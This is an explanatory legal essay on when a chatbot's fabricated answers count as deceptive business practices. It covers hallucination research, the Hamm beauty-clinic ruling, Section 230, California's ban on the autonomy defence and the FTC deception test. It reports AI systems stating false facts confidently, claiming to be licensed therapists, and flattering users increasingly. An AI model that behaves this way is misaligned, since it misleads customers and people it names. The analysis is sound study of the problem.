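# When a Chatbot's False Answer Is a Deceptive Business Practice

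## Fabricated answers and the laws that can reach them

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and generate new text. Sometimes a chatbot's answer is false, with nothing to indicate the error. Consumer-protection law forbids businesses to deceive their customers. Regulators and courts in several countries have had to work out whether a chatbot's false answer falls under that ban, and whether a company can violate it by what it says, or fails to say, about such answers.

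A fabrication, more commonly called a hallucination, is a false statement of fact that an AI system generates and presents as true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

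The definition covers outdated and misapplied information as well as pure invention. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, according to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, but some presented an outdated policy or figure as current, and some gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Researchers sometimes reserve the word "hallucination" for text with no basis in the training data, but a customer cannot tell from a chatbot's answer whether a refund rule is one the shop dropped last year or one that never existed.

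### Why language models fabricate

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and brackets follow patterns, so models make fewer errors with them as they grow. Birthdays follow no pattern, and if one is missing from the training text, the model can still produce a well-formed sentence that gives some date.

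Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, turned this observation into a theorem. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and then set up an easier task, a yes-or-no test. Half the statements in the test come from valid training text and half come at random from E, and the task is to tell which is which. Any language model can serve as the judge: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The authors prove that

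err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_iiv (for "is it valid") is its share of mistakes on the yes-or-no test, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. The last two terms are small in the cases that matter, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one and pretraining tends to keep δ low. So where nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, the model does badly on the yes-or-no test and generates falsehoods at roughly twice its error rate on that test or more. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. The paper also gives a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

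The theorem covers only the pretrained model. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce fabrication, and they could in principle teach it to output "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say fabrication survives this stage because of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If the question is someone's birthday, a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. This scoring also favours precise answers, since "September 30" might earn a point where "sometime in autumn" would not.

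OpenAI's published results for two of its models show the size of the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

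Scoring explains the guesses better than the confident wording. Many developers train models on the preferences of people who compare pairs of answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), those people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the training reinforces the confident style whether or not the content is right. It is less certain how much this training adds to fabrication. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback has reduced false answers, including the repetition of conspiracy theories, and a later overview, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), describes the effect as still under debate.

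Developers can reduce the number of false answers, for example by penalizing errors. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a three-point penalty, that threshold is 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

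In a follow-up published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice and withheld its answers if they conflicted. Over 4,326 questions, the safeguard reduced all four models' false answers, but also their right ones. A developer that competes on accuracy scores therefore has a reason to leave it out.

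Newer models fabricate less, and some kinds of fabrication have almost disappeared. A Stanford study took the prompts behind 50 published findings about model behaviour and reran them on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models hardly ever invented references, according to *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in a Russian technology magazine. The December 2026 results of *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a test of factual recall, still show a trade-off between answering and abstaining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among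 all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer, not how often it has the answer.

How often a chatbot guesses therefore depends partly on its developer. OpenAI itself says fabrications are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. In a draft policy of July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, attributed fabrication to technological limits. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique of that draft by the law firm ZwillGen, replies that developers choose when a model guesses and when it admits uncertainty, and calls this choice an engineering trade-off, "not an attempt to mislead". Even if developers do not mean to mislead anyone, that does not settle the legal question, because a practice can be deceptive under consumer law without any intent to deceive.

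### The parties and the deception test

A fabrication can involve up to four parties. The developer, such as OpenAI or Google, makes the AI model or general chatbot. The deployer is a business, such as a shop or an airline, that offers a chatbot to its own customers, often built on another company's model. In many cases there is no deployer, because developers also sell directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The customer reads the answer and may act on it. Some answers are about a third person, who is harmed by what other people come to believe. That person may never have used the chatbot and has no contract with anyone involved.

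In the United States, the central rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under the FTC's policy statement to Congress (1983), a business deceives customers if (1) its representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead them, (2) they are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and (3) the representation, omission or practice is material, meaning likely to affect their conduct or decisions about a product. A representation is what a business tells customers, in words or by implication. An omission is a fact it leaves out that customers need to avoid a false belief. The FTC's 2026 draft policy statement on AI uses the same three-part test (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026).

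Because the standard is whether a practice is likely to mislead, the FTC does not have to show that it fooled any particular person. Nor must the agency prove actual injury to consumers, according to a legal outline from the US advertisers' association ANA (2025). None of the three elements concerns state of mind, so an enforcer does not have to establish what, if anything, a language model "believed" when it generated a false sentence.

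### Five legal routes

Section 5 is one of several laws that can apply to a fabricated answer. These laws differ in who may bring a case, what they must prove, and whether the person harmed receives any money. The details vary by state and country.

| Legal route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 (US) | The FTC only | A representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and material | Orders to stop; refunds and penalties in narrower circumstances |
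| State consumer-protection law (US) | The state attorney general; in most states customers too | A deceptive practice as the state defines it; customers usually must also show a loss | Injunctions, civil penalties and refunds; damages for customers, in some states doubled or tripled |
| Misleading commercial practice (EU) | Depending on the country, public authorities, competitors and consumer associations; customers for their own remedies | False or misleading information, or a misleading omission, likely to cause an average consumer to take a decision they would not otherwise take | Injunctions and, in many countries, fines; compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract for customers |
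| Negligent misrepresentation | The person who relied on the statement | A false statement by someone who owed a duty of care and did not take it; reasonable reliance; a resulting loss | Damages for that loss |
| Defamation | The person or company the statement is about | A statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that harms reputation; in the US also its falsity and fault | Damages; sometimes a retraction or an injunction |

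The FTC's powers are strongest for stopping a practice. It can issue its own orders or ask a federal court for an injunction (Fair 2019). It also used injunction suits to recover money for consumers until 2021, when the Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC's main way to get refunds in an ordinary deception case is now to obtain an administrative order and then bring a second case in court. In that second case, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, although the basic test for deception does not require knowledge.

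State law fills part of this gap, since attorneys general can seek penalties and customers can often sue. Some states add requirements, such as that the business knew its statement was false. *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026) describes how attorneys general apply existing deceptive-practice laws to AI products, and Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI for deceptive practices in June 2026. Licensing law can also apply in some cases. Taylor and colleagues report that Pennsylvania's Department of State has brought an action against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI over chatbot personas that claimed to be psychiatrists with Pennsylvania medical licences.

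The European rules come from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into its own law. Germany did so in its Unfair Competition Act, the UWG. A claimant who wants a court to order a company to stop a practice does not have to prove intention, negligence or actual loss, as is also true under Section 5 of the US FTC Act.

Negligent misrepresentation and defamation are private claims with different requirements. A negligence case centers on how much care the company took with its chatbot, so evidence about training, testing and known error rates bears directly on the outcome. Under Section 5, by contrast, a company can be liable for deception even if it was careful. Defamation is the only one of the five routes designed for a third person whom the false answer is about, and it doesn't require a sale or a customer.

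### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases, A to D, separate the questions that real disputes tend to mix together.

**Case A.** An online shoe shop runs a support bot on a model it rents from a developer. A customer asks about returns before she buys. The bot answers that she may send back worn shoes within 60 days for a full refund. The shop's written policy, on another page of its site, allows returns only of unworn shoes, within 14 days. She buys a pair, wears them for a month, and then asks for a refund, which the shop refuses.

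**Case B.** A man who pays monthly for a general chatbot asks it how long he has to challenge his dismissal from a job. The chatbot cites a statute that doesn't exist and gives a deadline of one year. The real deadline passes while he gathers his papers. The text box has a notice below it that the chatbot can make mistakes. The developer never wrote or approved the answer and had no stake in what the man did with it.

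**Case C.** Someone asks a general chatbot about a named accountant in their town, and it answers that she was convicted of stealing from clients. She has no criminal record and has never used the chatbot. The person who asked has bought nothing from her, and the answer did not lead them to buy anything from the developer.

**Case D.** A developer advertises that its chatbot answers legal questions with 98% accuracy, but it measured 81% in its own tests. The company's staff wrote the false claim themselves, and it would still be false if the chatbot had answered all of a particular customer's questions correctly.

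## Whether a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own statement

Deception law regulates what businesses do in trade, so it covers a fabrication only if a business is responsible for it. When a company's staff write the false sentence themselves, as in case D, nobody disputes that the claim is the company's. But no employee chooses the words of a chatbot's answer, and companies have argued that the answer is therefore someone else's statement, or no one's.

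This argument has to work in two situations. In the first, a deployer's chatbot answers questions about the deployer's own goods, prices or staff, as the shoe shop's bot does in case A. The answer works like advertising because it reaches customers while they are deciding whether to buy and describes what they would be buying. In the second, the answers are the product. The man in case B pays for a general chatbot to get answers, and the false one is about employment law, not anything the developer sells. In either situation, a court has to decide whether the statement is the company's own and whether the company made it in trade, meaning in connection with selling or supplying something. A German court has dealt with the first situation in detail, but the second is mostly unsettled.

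### The beauty clinic's chatbot

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, Germany, ruled in a case about a chatbot that gave two doctors titles they did not have (case 4 UKl 3/25). The claimant, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association for the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, has published the judgment. The defendant, Aesthetify GmbH, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors practise there as doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination.

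Aesthetify's website had a chatbot that answered visitors' questions and could book appointments. On 3 April 2025 it received three questions about the directors. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes. That title exists, but neither man holds it. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered that both were specialists in aesthetic medicine, and when asked simply whether they were specialists, it answered that they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither of these titles exists. All three answers ended by offering an appointment.

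The website advertised that some of the clinic's current and former doctors were specialists, but it never described the directors that way. Aesthetify said that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's web pages and answers to frequent questions.

A week later, the association sent a warning letter asking for 260 euros in costs and a signed undertaking, backed by a penalty, that the company would not repeat the claims. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It then had the bot instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt", and had a filter added to remove the word from the output. The company admitted that the answers were false and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it would not sign the undertaking or pay the costs.

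In court, the company's main defence was that the answers were not its own conduct. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, on statistical probabilities, and that nobody controlled its individual answers, so no human decision lay behind them. The judges started from the UWG, which defines a commercial practice as any conduct for the benefit of a business, before, during or after a transaction, that is directly and objectively connected with selling goods or services or with making or performing a contract. Conduct includes the use of technical means. Aesthetify was responsible for running the chatbot and had decisive influence over how it communicated with customers. The judges took the repair as proof that the company had enough control over the tool, since it could stop the false answers with one instruction and one filter. The law firm Härting reduces this to two conditions, that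 the business is responsible for the system and that it can exert sufficient influence over it.

Aesthetify also argued that the chatbot was a "black box", because nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some mixture had produced the answers. The court accepted that no one could trace an individual answer to a human decision, but held that this made no difference. It relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about an online contract generator. Users typed in their details and software assembled a contract without human involvement. The Federal Court, applying a different statute, on legal services, treated the result as an act of the company behind the software.

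The Hamm judges acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, which is that the generator combined blocks of text people had written in advance and the chatbot perhaps did not. They replied first that in both cases the software handled the individual query entirely by itself, and second that the chatbot also drew on material its operator had supplied. The second reply fits the facts poorly, since by Aesthetify's account that material contained nothing false about the directors. The first is stronger because it depends on the company's decision to use the system, not on where the sentences came from.

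Aesthetify could not avoid liability by pointing to its outside supplier, because under the UWG a business answers for the agents it engages. The correct source texts did not excuse it either. The company argued that it could be liable only for neglecting a duty to check, and that it had no reason to foresee these errors. The court replied that such duties concern businesses that give other people the chance to break the law, such as an online marketplace where third parties sell goods. A chatbot is not a third party, so Aesthetify was liable for its own infringement. The court similarly found that a 2013 decision on Google's autocomplete suggestions did not apply. That decision dealt with liability for contributing to an interference with personality rights, a form of liability that no longer applies in unfair competition law.

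The main reasoning therefore does not depend on how careful the company was. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the approach as effectively strict liability for what a company's chatbot tells visitors to its website. Härting points out that a business can hardly foresee every answer its chatbot will give, and will often learn of an infringement only after the chatbot has produced it.

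The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if it had owed only a duty of care. People considering a cosmetic procedure have an obvious interest in the doctor's qualifications, the clinic advertised the titles its other doctors held, and standards in health care are especially strict. A careful operator would have expected the question, realised that the chatbot might fabricate an answer, and installed the safeguard before launch, since it proved easy to install afterwards. This second argument is narrower than the first, because it would not cover a false answer to a question nobody could have expected. The three questions in this case were neutral, and the court left open whether a user who provokes a false answer with a leading question could complain of it.

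Aesthetify's last defence was that the answers had no commercial relevance, the German counterpart of materiality. It argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would in any case look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The court saw no basis in general experience for assuming that consumers think chatbot answers need checking. It held that many consumers instead place particular trust in a computer's answer, because people generally see machines as less prone to error than humans. It added that Aesthetify would be unlikely to have chosen a chatbot to talk to potential customers if they distrusted its answers. The court cited no survey to support this view of consumers and did not separately address the argument about the profiles. A company with good evidence of how its customers use a chatbot might do better with this defence.

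The association won on every point. Aesthetify may no longer describe its directors by any of the three titles in dealings with consumers. For each culpable breach, it risks a fine of up to 250,000 euros or, for the directors, detention of up to six months. An order was still needed after the company changed the chatbot, because under German law a first infringement implies a risk of repetition, and usually only an undertaking backed by a penalty removes that risk. The company must also pay the 260 euros, with interest, and the costs of the case. No patient was a party, and the association did not have to show that anyone had booked a treatment because of the answers.

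The judgment is not final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) explains that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case depends on new questions about who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements. In November 2026, *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten, still presented Hamm as the ruling that insurance brokers should heed, and no decision from the Federal Court of Justice had been reported. In *Liability for AI* (2026), the Swiss lawyer Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach a similar result under their own unfair-competition statute. In Canada, a tribunal had already rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity.

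### Passing on someone else's words

Companies that carry other people's statements have an older and better defence. A television station that broadcasts a dishonest advertisement has not necessarily deceived anyone itself. If the same reasoning covered chatbots, a company could say it had merely passed on text from a model supplier or the web.

The High Court of Australia's *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013) shows what that defence requires. Between 2005 and 2008, Google displayed "sponsored links", which were short paid advertisements, next to its ordinary search results. By the time the case reached the High Court, nobody disputed that several of these advertisements were misleading. The consumer regulator, the ACCC, argued that Google had itself engaged in misleading conduct by displaying them. The ACCC lost at trial, won on appeal, and lost in the High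 Court.

Australian law, like Section 5, does not require an intent to mislead, so good faith alone could not protect Google from liability. Google won because it had not written the advertising links and had not adopted or endorsed them. The advertiser specified each link's headline, web address and text, and chose the search terms that would trigger it. The joint judgment quoted an earlier case in which the carrier of a false statement escaped liability if it "is and is seen to be a mere conduit". Whether a company has adopted a statement depends on how it would appear to ordinary and reasonable members of the audience. In a summary of the ruling, the High Court of Australia (2013) explained that ordinary and reasonable users would have understood the claims as the advertisers' own.

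An advertiser could choose to have a user's search terms appear as the ad's headline, and Google's system then combined them with the advertiser's own text. Mulcahy and Paterson, writing for the University of Melbourne, note that combining the text in this way did not make Google the author. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Express law No. 182*, Justice Hayne also found for Google but disagreed with other judges by rejecting endorsement or adoption as the relevant test.

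The conduit defence fits a fabricated answer badly because it depends on the company passing on someone else's representation, and a fabricated refund policy or court deadline has no earlier source. A separate Australian defence protects publishers who receive an advertisement in the ordinary course of business and have no reason to suspect it. It raises the same difficulty, since nobody sends a chatbot's operator the fabricated sentence for publication. Visitors to a shop's website also reasonably take its support bot to be speaking for the shop, which counts against the company. The conduit defence is more plausible where a general chatbot summarises a named web page, links to it, and repeats an error that is on the page, because the customer can then see who made the original statement.

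### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects companies that run an "interactive computer service", such as a website, and the people who use it. Courts may not treat either as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a lie on Facebook, the injured person can sue the author but generally not Facebook's owner, Meta. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. For a chatbot, the dispute is whether its answers come only from "another" provider or whether the company that runs it also helped create them.

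Those who think the protection does not apply say that the chatbot's operator itself provides the information. Reason magazine calls the chatbot the content provider, unlike a social network, where users write the posts. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* adds that generative AI is commercially valuable because it produces new text, since a program that only copied existing pages would offer little that a search engine does not.

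AI companies can argue that a chatbot merely remixes what other people wrote in its training data. The Daily Journal article finds that this argument fails when the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, and that this has never excused anyone from liability. A ruling on the data company LiveRamp, though not about chatbots, also suggests that a company can become the author of something new it assembles from other sources' material. LiveRamp offered files on individuals for sale, and the court treated it as the content provider of those files because it was at least partly responsible for creating them (Goldman, 2026, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*).

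A more serious argument that Section 230 protects developers comes from how courts have treated algorithms. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) compares a protected platform to the owner of a pipe, who is not responsible for the quality of the water others send through it. Federal appeals courts have protected automated recommendations because they found the software neutral towards the content it promoted. In 2024 a California federal court also upheld the protection for a platform that used generative AI to moderate users' posts. A developer could argue that its model is neutral in the same sense because it applies the same procedure to every question and the user's prompt determines the subject. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts have extended Section 230 as far as possible and will continue to do so. However, another federal appeals court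 held in 2024 that TikTok's personalised recommendations fell outside the statute, even though users had made all the videos.

In two decisions on 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, drew a useful line between spreading false content and helping to create it. Both cases concerned advertisements on Meta's platforms that drew people into buying Chinese penny stocks at prices scammers had inflated. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scam more widely. Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because the scammers alone had produced the false content. He refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used AI to generate some of the advertisements' text and images.

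The judge in *Bouck* addressed the argument that the user's prompt is responsible for the output. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the false language without the scammers' "inspiration", but that the language was "still the creation of Meta". The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that the ruling can be read to mean that Section 230 does not protect new text from a model, but may still protect text the model copies word for word from users or from its index. If that is right, a chatbot's fabrications have the weakest claim to protection of all its outputs.

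*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that the judge made no findings of fact, because he was deciding a motion to dismiss and had to assume that the allegations were true. Seeborg later dismissed the case, on 11 June 2026, under a federal statute that bars certain state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. He reasoned that if Meta helped to create the advertisements, the suit was "necessarily based on the falsity of Meta's statements". The theory that Meta helped to create them had defeated its Section 230 defence, but it also made the generated text Meta's own statement, which brought the suit under the securities statute. In an ordinary consumer case, where no securities law applies, the same theory would help the plaintiff. Baran and colleagues add that under the Lanham Act, the federal law against false advertising, a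 platform that merely assists an advertiser is liable only if it knew of the deception, but one that counts as the creator of the advertisement could be liable without that knowledge.

Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to the output of a general chatbot. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described its application to generative features that transform or summarise content as a question of first impression. A suit against Elon Musk's company xAI may test the point, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026). Three Tennessee teenagers filed it in March 2026 over sexual images that xAI's Grok chatbot allegedly made from their photographs. Other plaintiffs avoid the question by suing over a chatbot's design. In the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida federal court let such claims proceed in 2025 without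 deciding whether the defendants were publishers, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to rule out immunity for AI-generated content, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

Even where Section 230 is available as a defence, it now protects companies less. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held on 10 August 2026 that the statute is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick criticises the ruling in Techdirt's *section 230* archive as a serious loss, because the statute's main benefit was to end weak cases as early as possible. An AI company could now have to pay for more of a lawsuit before learning whether its chatbot's text counts as someone else's content.

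### California's ban on the autonomy defence

A California statute rules out one of Aesthetify's arguments. Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. In a civil action alleging harm from an AI system, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the developer of a model, a firm that adapts it, and a shop that puts it on its website.

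The ban still lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or company was partly at fault, according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. If Aesthetify had faced a claim for damages in California, it could not have relied on the chatbot's autonomy, but it could have pointed to Curia Consulting's share of the fault and, in a negligence claim, argued that nobody could have expected the answers. The statute also creates no new claim, so a customer still has to prove that the answer was a misleading representation, or whatever else the chosen legal route requires. The statute does not mention Section 230 either, so it does not stop a developer from arguing under that section that someone else provided the information.

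The ban also applies only where the AI allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff". That phrase fits a customer who lost money better than it fits an attorney general seeking penalties on the public's behalf. It is unsettled whether the ban binds defendants in such penalty suits. The ban does not govern an FTC case under Section 5, because Section 5 is federal law.

Judges may not need a statute to reach the same result. In *Bouck*, Meta said that software, not staff, had reviewed the scam advertisements. Judge Seeborg called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software for the task. Goldman objects that Seeborg passed too quickly over the hard question of when a company knows something that only its machines have processed. The objection matters for claims that require knowledge, such as aiding a fraud, but has less force against a deception claim under Section 5, which does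 not require it. The Ninth Circuit took an approach similar to Seeborg's in an August 2026 hacking case. In Techdirt's *negligence* archive, Masnick reports the court's view that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing", and adds that the challenge is to work out which person.

### The shoe shop and the subscriber

Case A is close to Hamm. The shoe shop chose to run the bot, could instruct it, and used it to answer a customer's question about the terms of a sale she was considering. A German court that followed Hamm would treat the 60-day promise as the shop's own commercial practice. It would not matter that the shop had rented the model or, at least for deciding whose statement it was, that the correct policy was on another page. The conduit defence would fail because no outside speaker had made the promise and the customer had good reason to think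 it came from the shop.

In the United States the shop has one argument that Aesthetify lacked. Section 230 protects users of an interactive computer service as well as providers, so the shop could argue that it is a user of the developer's service and that the developer is the "other" content provider. But the statute also counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for developing content as a content provider, and a shop that configured the bot, supplied its policy pages and had it answer questions about returns arguably shared in developing the answer. DLA Piper found no American decision like Hamm as of June 2026, so this remains a prediction, but it is hard to see why a business should be responsible for its returns page and not for a bot that answers questions about the same returns.

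Case B is harder, but mainly for reasons other than control. The developer trained the model, decided how readily it would guess, and runs it on its own servers, so it has more influence over the answers than Aesthetify had. In a 2025 copyright case, a Munich court held the operators of a language model liable for its outputs because they controlled the infringing act, according to the court's headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025). The court held that control could pass to a user who provoked the output, but that simple prompts did not have this effect. The ruling, which was under appeal, offers a possible answer to the question Hamm left open about leading questions, and the man in case B asked a simple question. German courts have also acted against false answers from general systems. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches* reports that the Aachen Regional Court barred Google from spreading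 false statements in its AI Mode. A Munich court has also ruled on Google's AI Overviews.

The main difficulty in case B is showing a link to trade. The shop's false answer described the bargain on offer, while the developer's described employment law. The developer's answer can be seen as a faulty product, like a street map with a road in the wrong place. The map's buyer can complain about its quality, but the publisher has not obviously made a sales claim about the road. On this view, the representation that matters is what the developer told customers about the chatbot, for example that it gives reliable legal information. The fabricated deadline is evidence that this claim was untrue.

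One can reasonably argue that every answer a chatbot gives a subscriber is a statement in trade, even when its subject has nothing to do with the developer's business. The definition that the Hamm court applied covers conduct after a sale and conduct connected with performing a contract, and the developer performs its contract by answering subscribers' questions. Section 5 covers deceptive practices as well as representations, and the developer supplies the answers commercially. No court has yet accepted this argument for a general chatbot's paying customer. If one did, the man in case B would still have to deal with the notice below the text box and show that the false deadline affected the kind of decision that consumer law protects.

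The two situations are also harder to distinguish when a general chatbot makes claims about itself. In *Garcia*, a mother sued Character.AI and Google after her son's suicide and alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). When a chatbot falsely claims to be a licensed therapist, it is describing the service the user is receiving, much as Aesthetify's chatbot described the doctors. If the chatbot in case B had also said that a qualified employment lawyer had checked the one-year deadline, that would be a statement about the developer's own service, and the reasoning in Hamm would apply to it far more easily than to the deadline itself.

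## When a confident answer misleads a reasonable customer

Even when a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own statement, it is deceptive under Section 5 only if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC first works out what the business conveyed, then asks how a reasonable customer in the same situation would have understood it.

### Express and implied claims

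The FTC defines a misrepresentation as an express or implied statement contrary to fact. The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning. The 60-day refund promise in case A and the one-year deadline in case B were express claims.

An implied claim is a message that customers take from a communication that does not state it. The main American authority is *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1992), a decision about cheese slices by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Between 1985 and 1987, Kraft advertised that it made each slice from five ounces of milk, and reminded parents that children need calcium. Processing removes about 30% of the calcium in that milk. The advertisements did not state that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, but the FTC found that they implied it.

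Kraft replied that its words were true, and that the FTC's five commissioners could not tell what shoppers would read into them without a survey. The court rejected both arguments. Literally true words can mislead, and the FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis to identify an implied claim that is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". Some implied claims are obvious and others are barely discernible, so the FTC turns to surveys or expert testimony when it cannot confidently identify a claim from the advertisement alone. The judges conceded that there was a compelling policy argument for generally requiring such evidence.

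The Sixth Circuit decided *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), another appeal from an FTC order, based on surveys. ECM sold an additive for plastics and called the treated plastic "biodegradable". The FTC held that the word alone implied the plastic would break down completely in a landfill within five years, which was false. The FTC's expert collected nearly 29,000 survey responses. Adding the word to a plastic bottle raised the share of people who expected it to decompose fully within five years from 13% to at least 44%. ECM attacked the method, but its own expert's telephone survey of 400 people had found that 23% held the same belief about biodegradable things. The court said that this survey would have been enough by itself.

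Some implied claims in chatbot answers are as plain as Kraft's. If a customer asks whether she can return worn shoes and the bot replies "Yes, just send them back", nobody needs a survey to show that the reply implies the shop will accept the return. The reply may also imply that someone has checked the shop's policy, but that is much less obvious.

### The reasonable customer

An interpretation can be reasonable even if most customers do not share it. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and the Sixth Circuit cited earlier cases in which misleading 10% to 15% had been enough. These percentages measure the share of recipients whom a message misleads, not how often a business sends it. Suppose a support bot gives 95 customers the correct returns policy and five customers a false one. The shop could not argue that 5% is too few,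 because all five customers who received the false answer would naturally have believed it.

A reasonable customer also need not be well informed. The court rejected ECM's argument that expecting plastic to disappear in five years was unreasonable because it was unscientific, saying that scientific validity is not the standard. It would probably also reject a developer's argument that anyone who understands language models knows that they generate likely text and may not look anything up. The law does not protect every misunderstanding, though. The FTC's policy statement quotes an old decision saying that a seller of "Danish pastry" does not deceive the few people who think all of it comes from Denmark. Similarly, a customer who asks a shop's bot to invent a story about lifelong refunds could not reasonably treat the story as the shop's policy.

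If a business aims its product at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. The policy statement contrasts terminally ill people, who may be especially open to exaggerated claims of a cure, with doctors, who know more about drugs than the public does. A legal research tool sold only to law firms would therefore have more demanding readers than the general chatbot in case B. Lawyers know they must look up a statute before they rely on it, while someone who has just lost a job may not know where to look.

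The FTC judges all of this by the net impression, the overall meaning a reasonable customer takes from the whole communication. Under an FTC notice in the Federal Register (2016), an advertisement's net impression depends on its format as well as its words. For a chatbot, that would include the answer, any sources it cites, the screen layout, what the company told customers when they signed up, and any warning they were likely to notice. A true sentence elsewhere does not necessarily correct the impression left by a false one. Kraft eventually added the true calcium figure in small print, but an FTC judge found the added line too confusing and inconspicuous to change the impression.

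The FTC does not need to find anyone who believed the statement, so its staff can work from a company's chat logs or ask the bot ordinary questions and record the answers.

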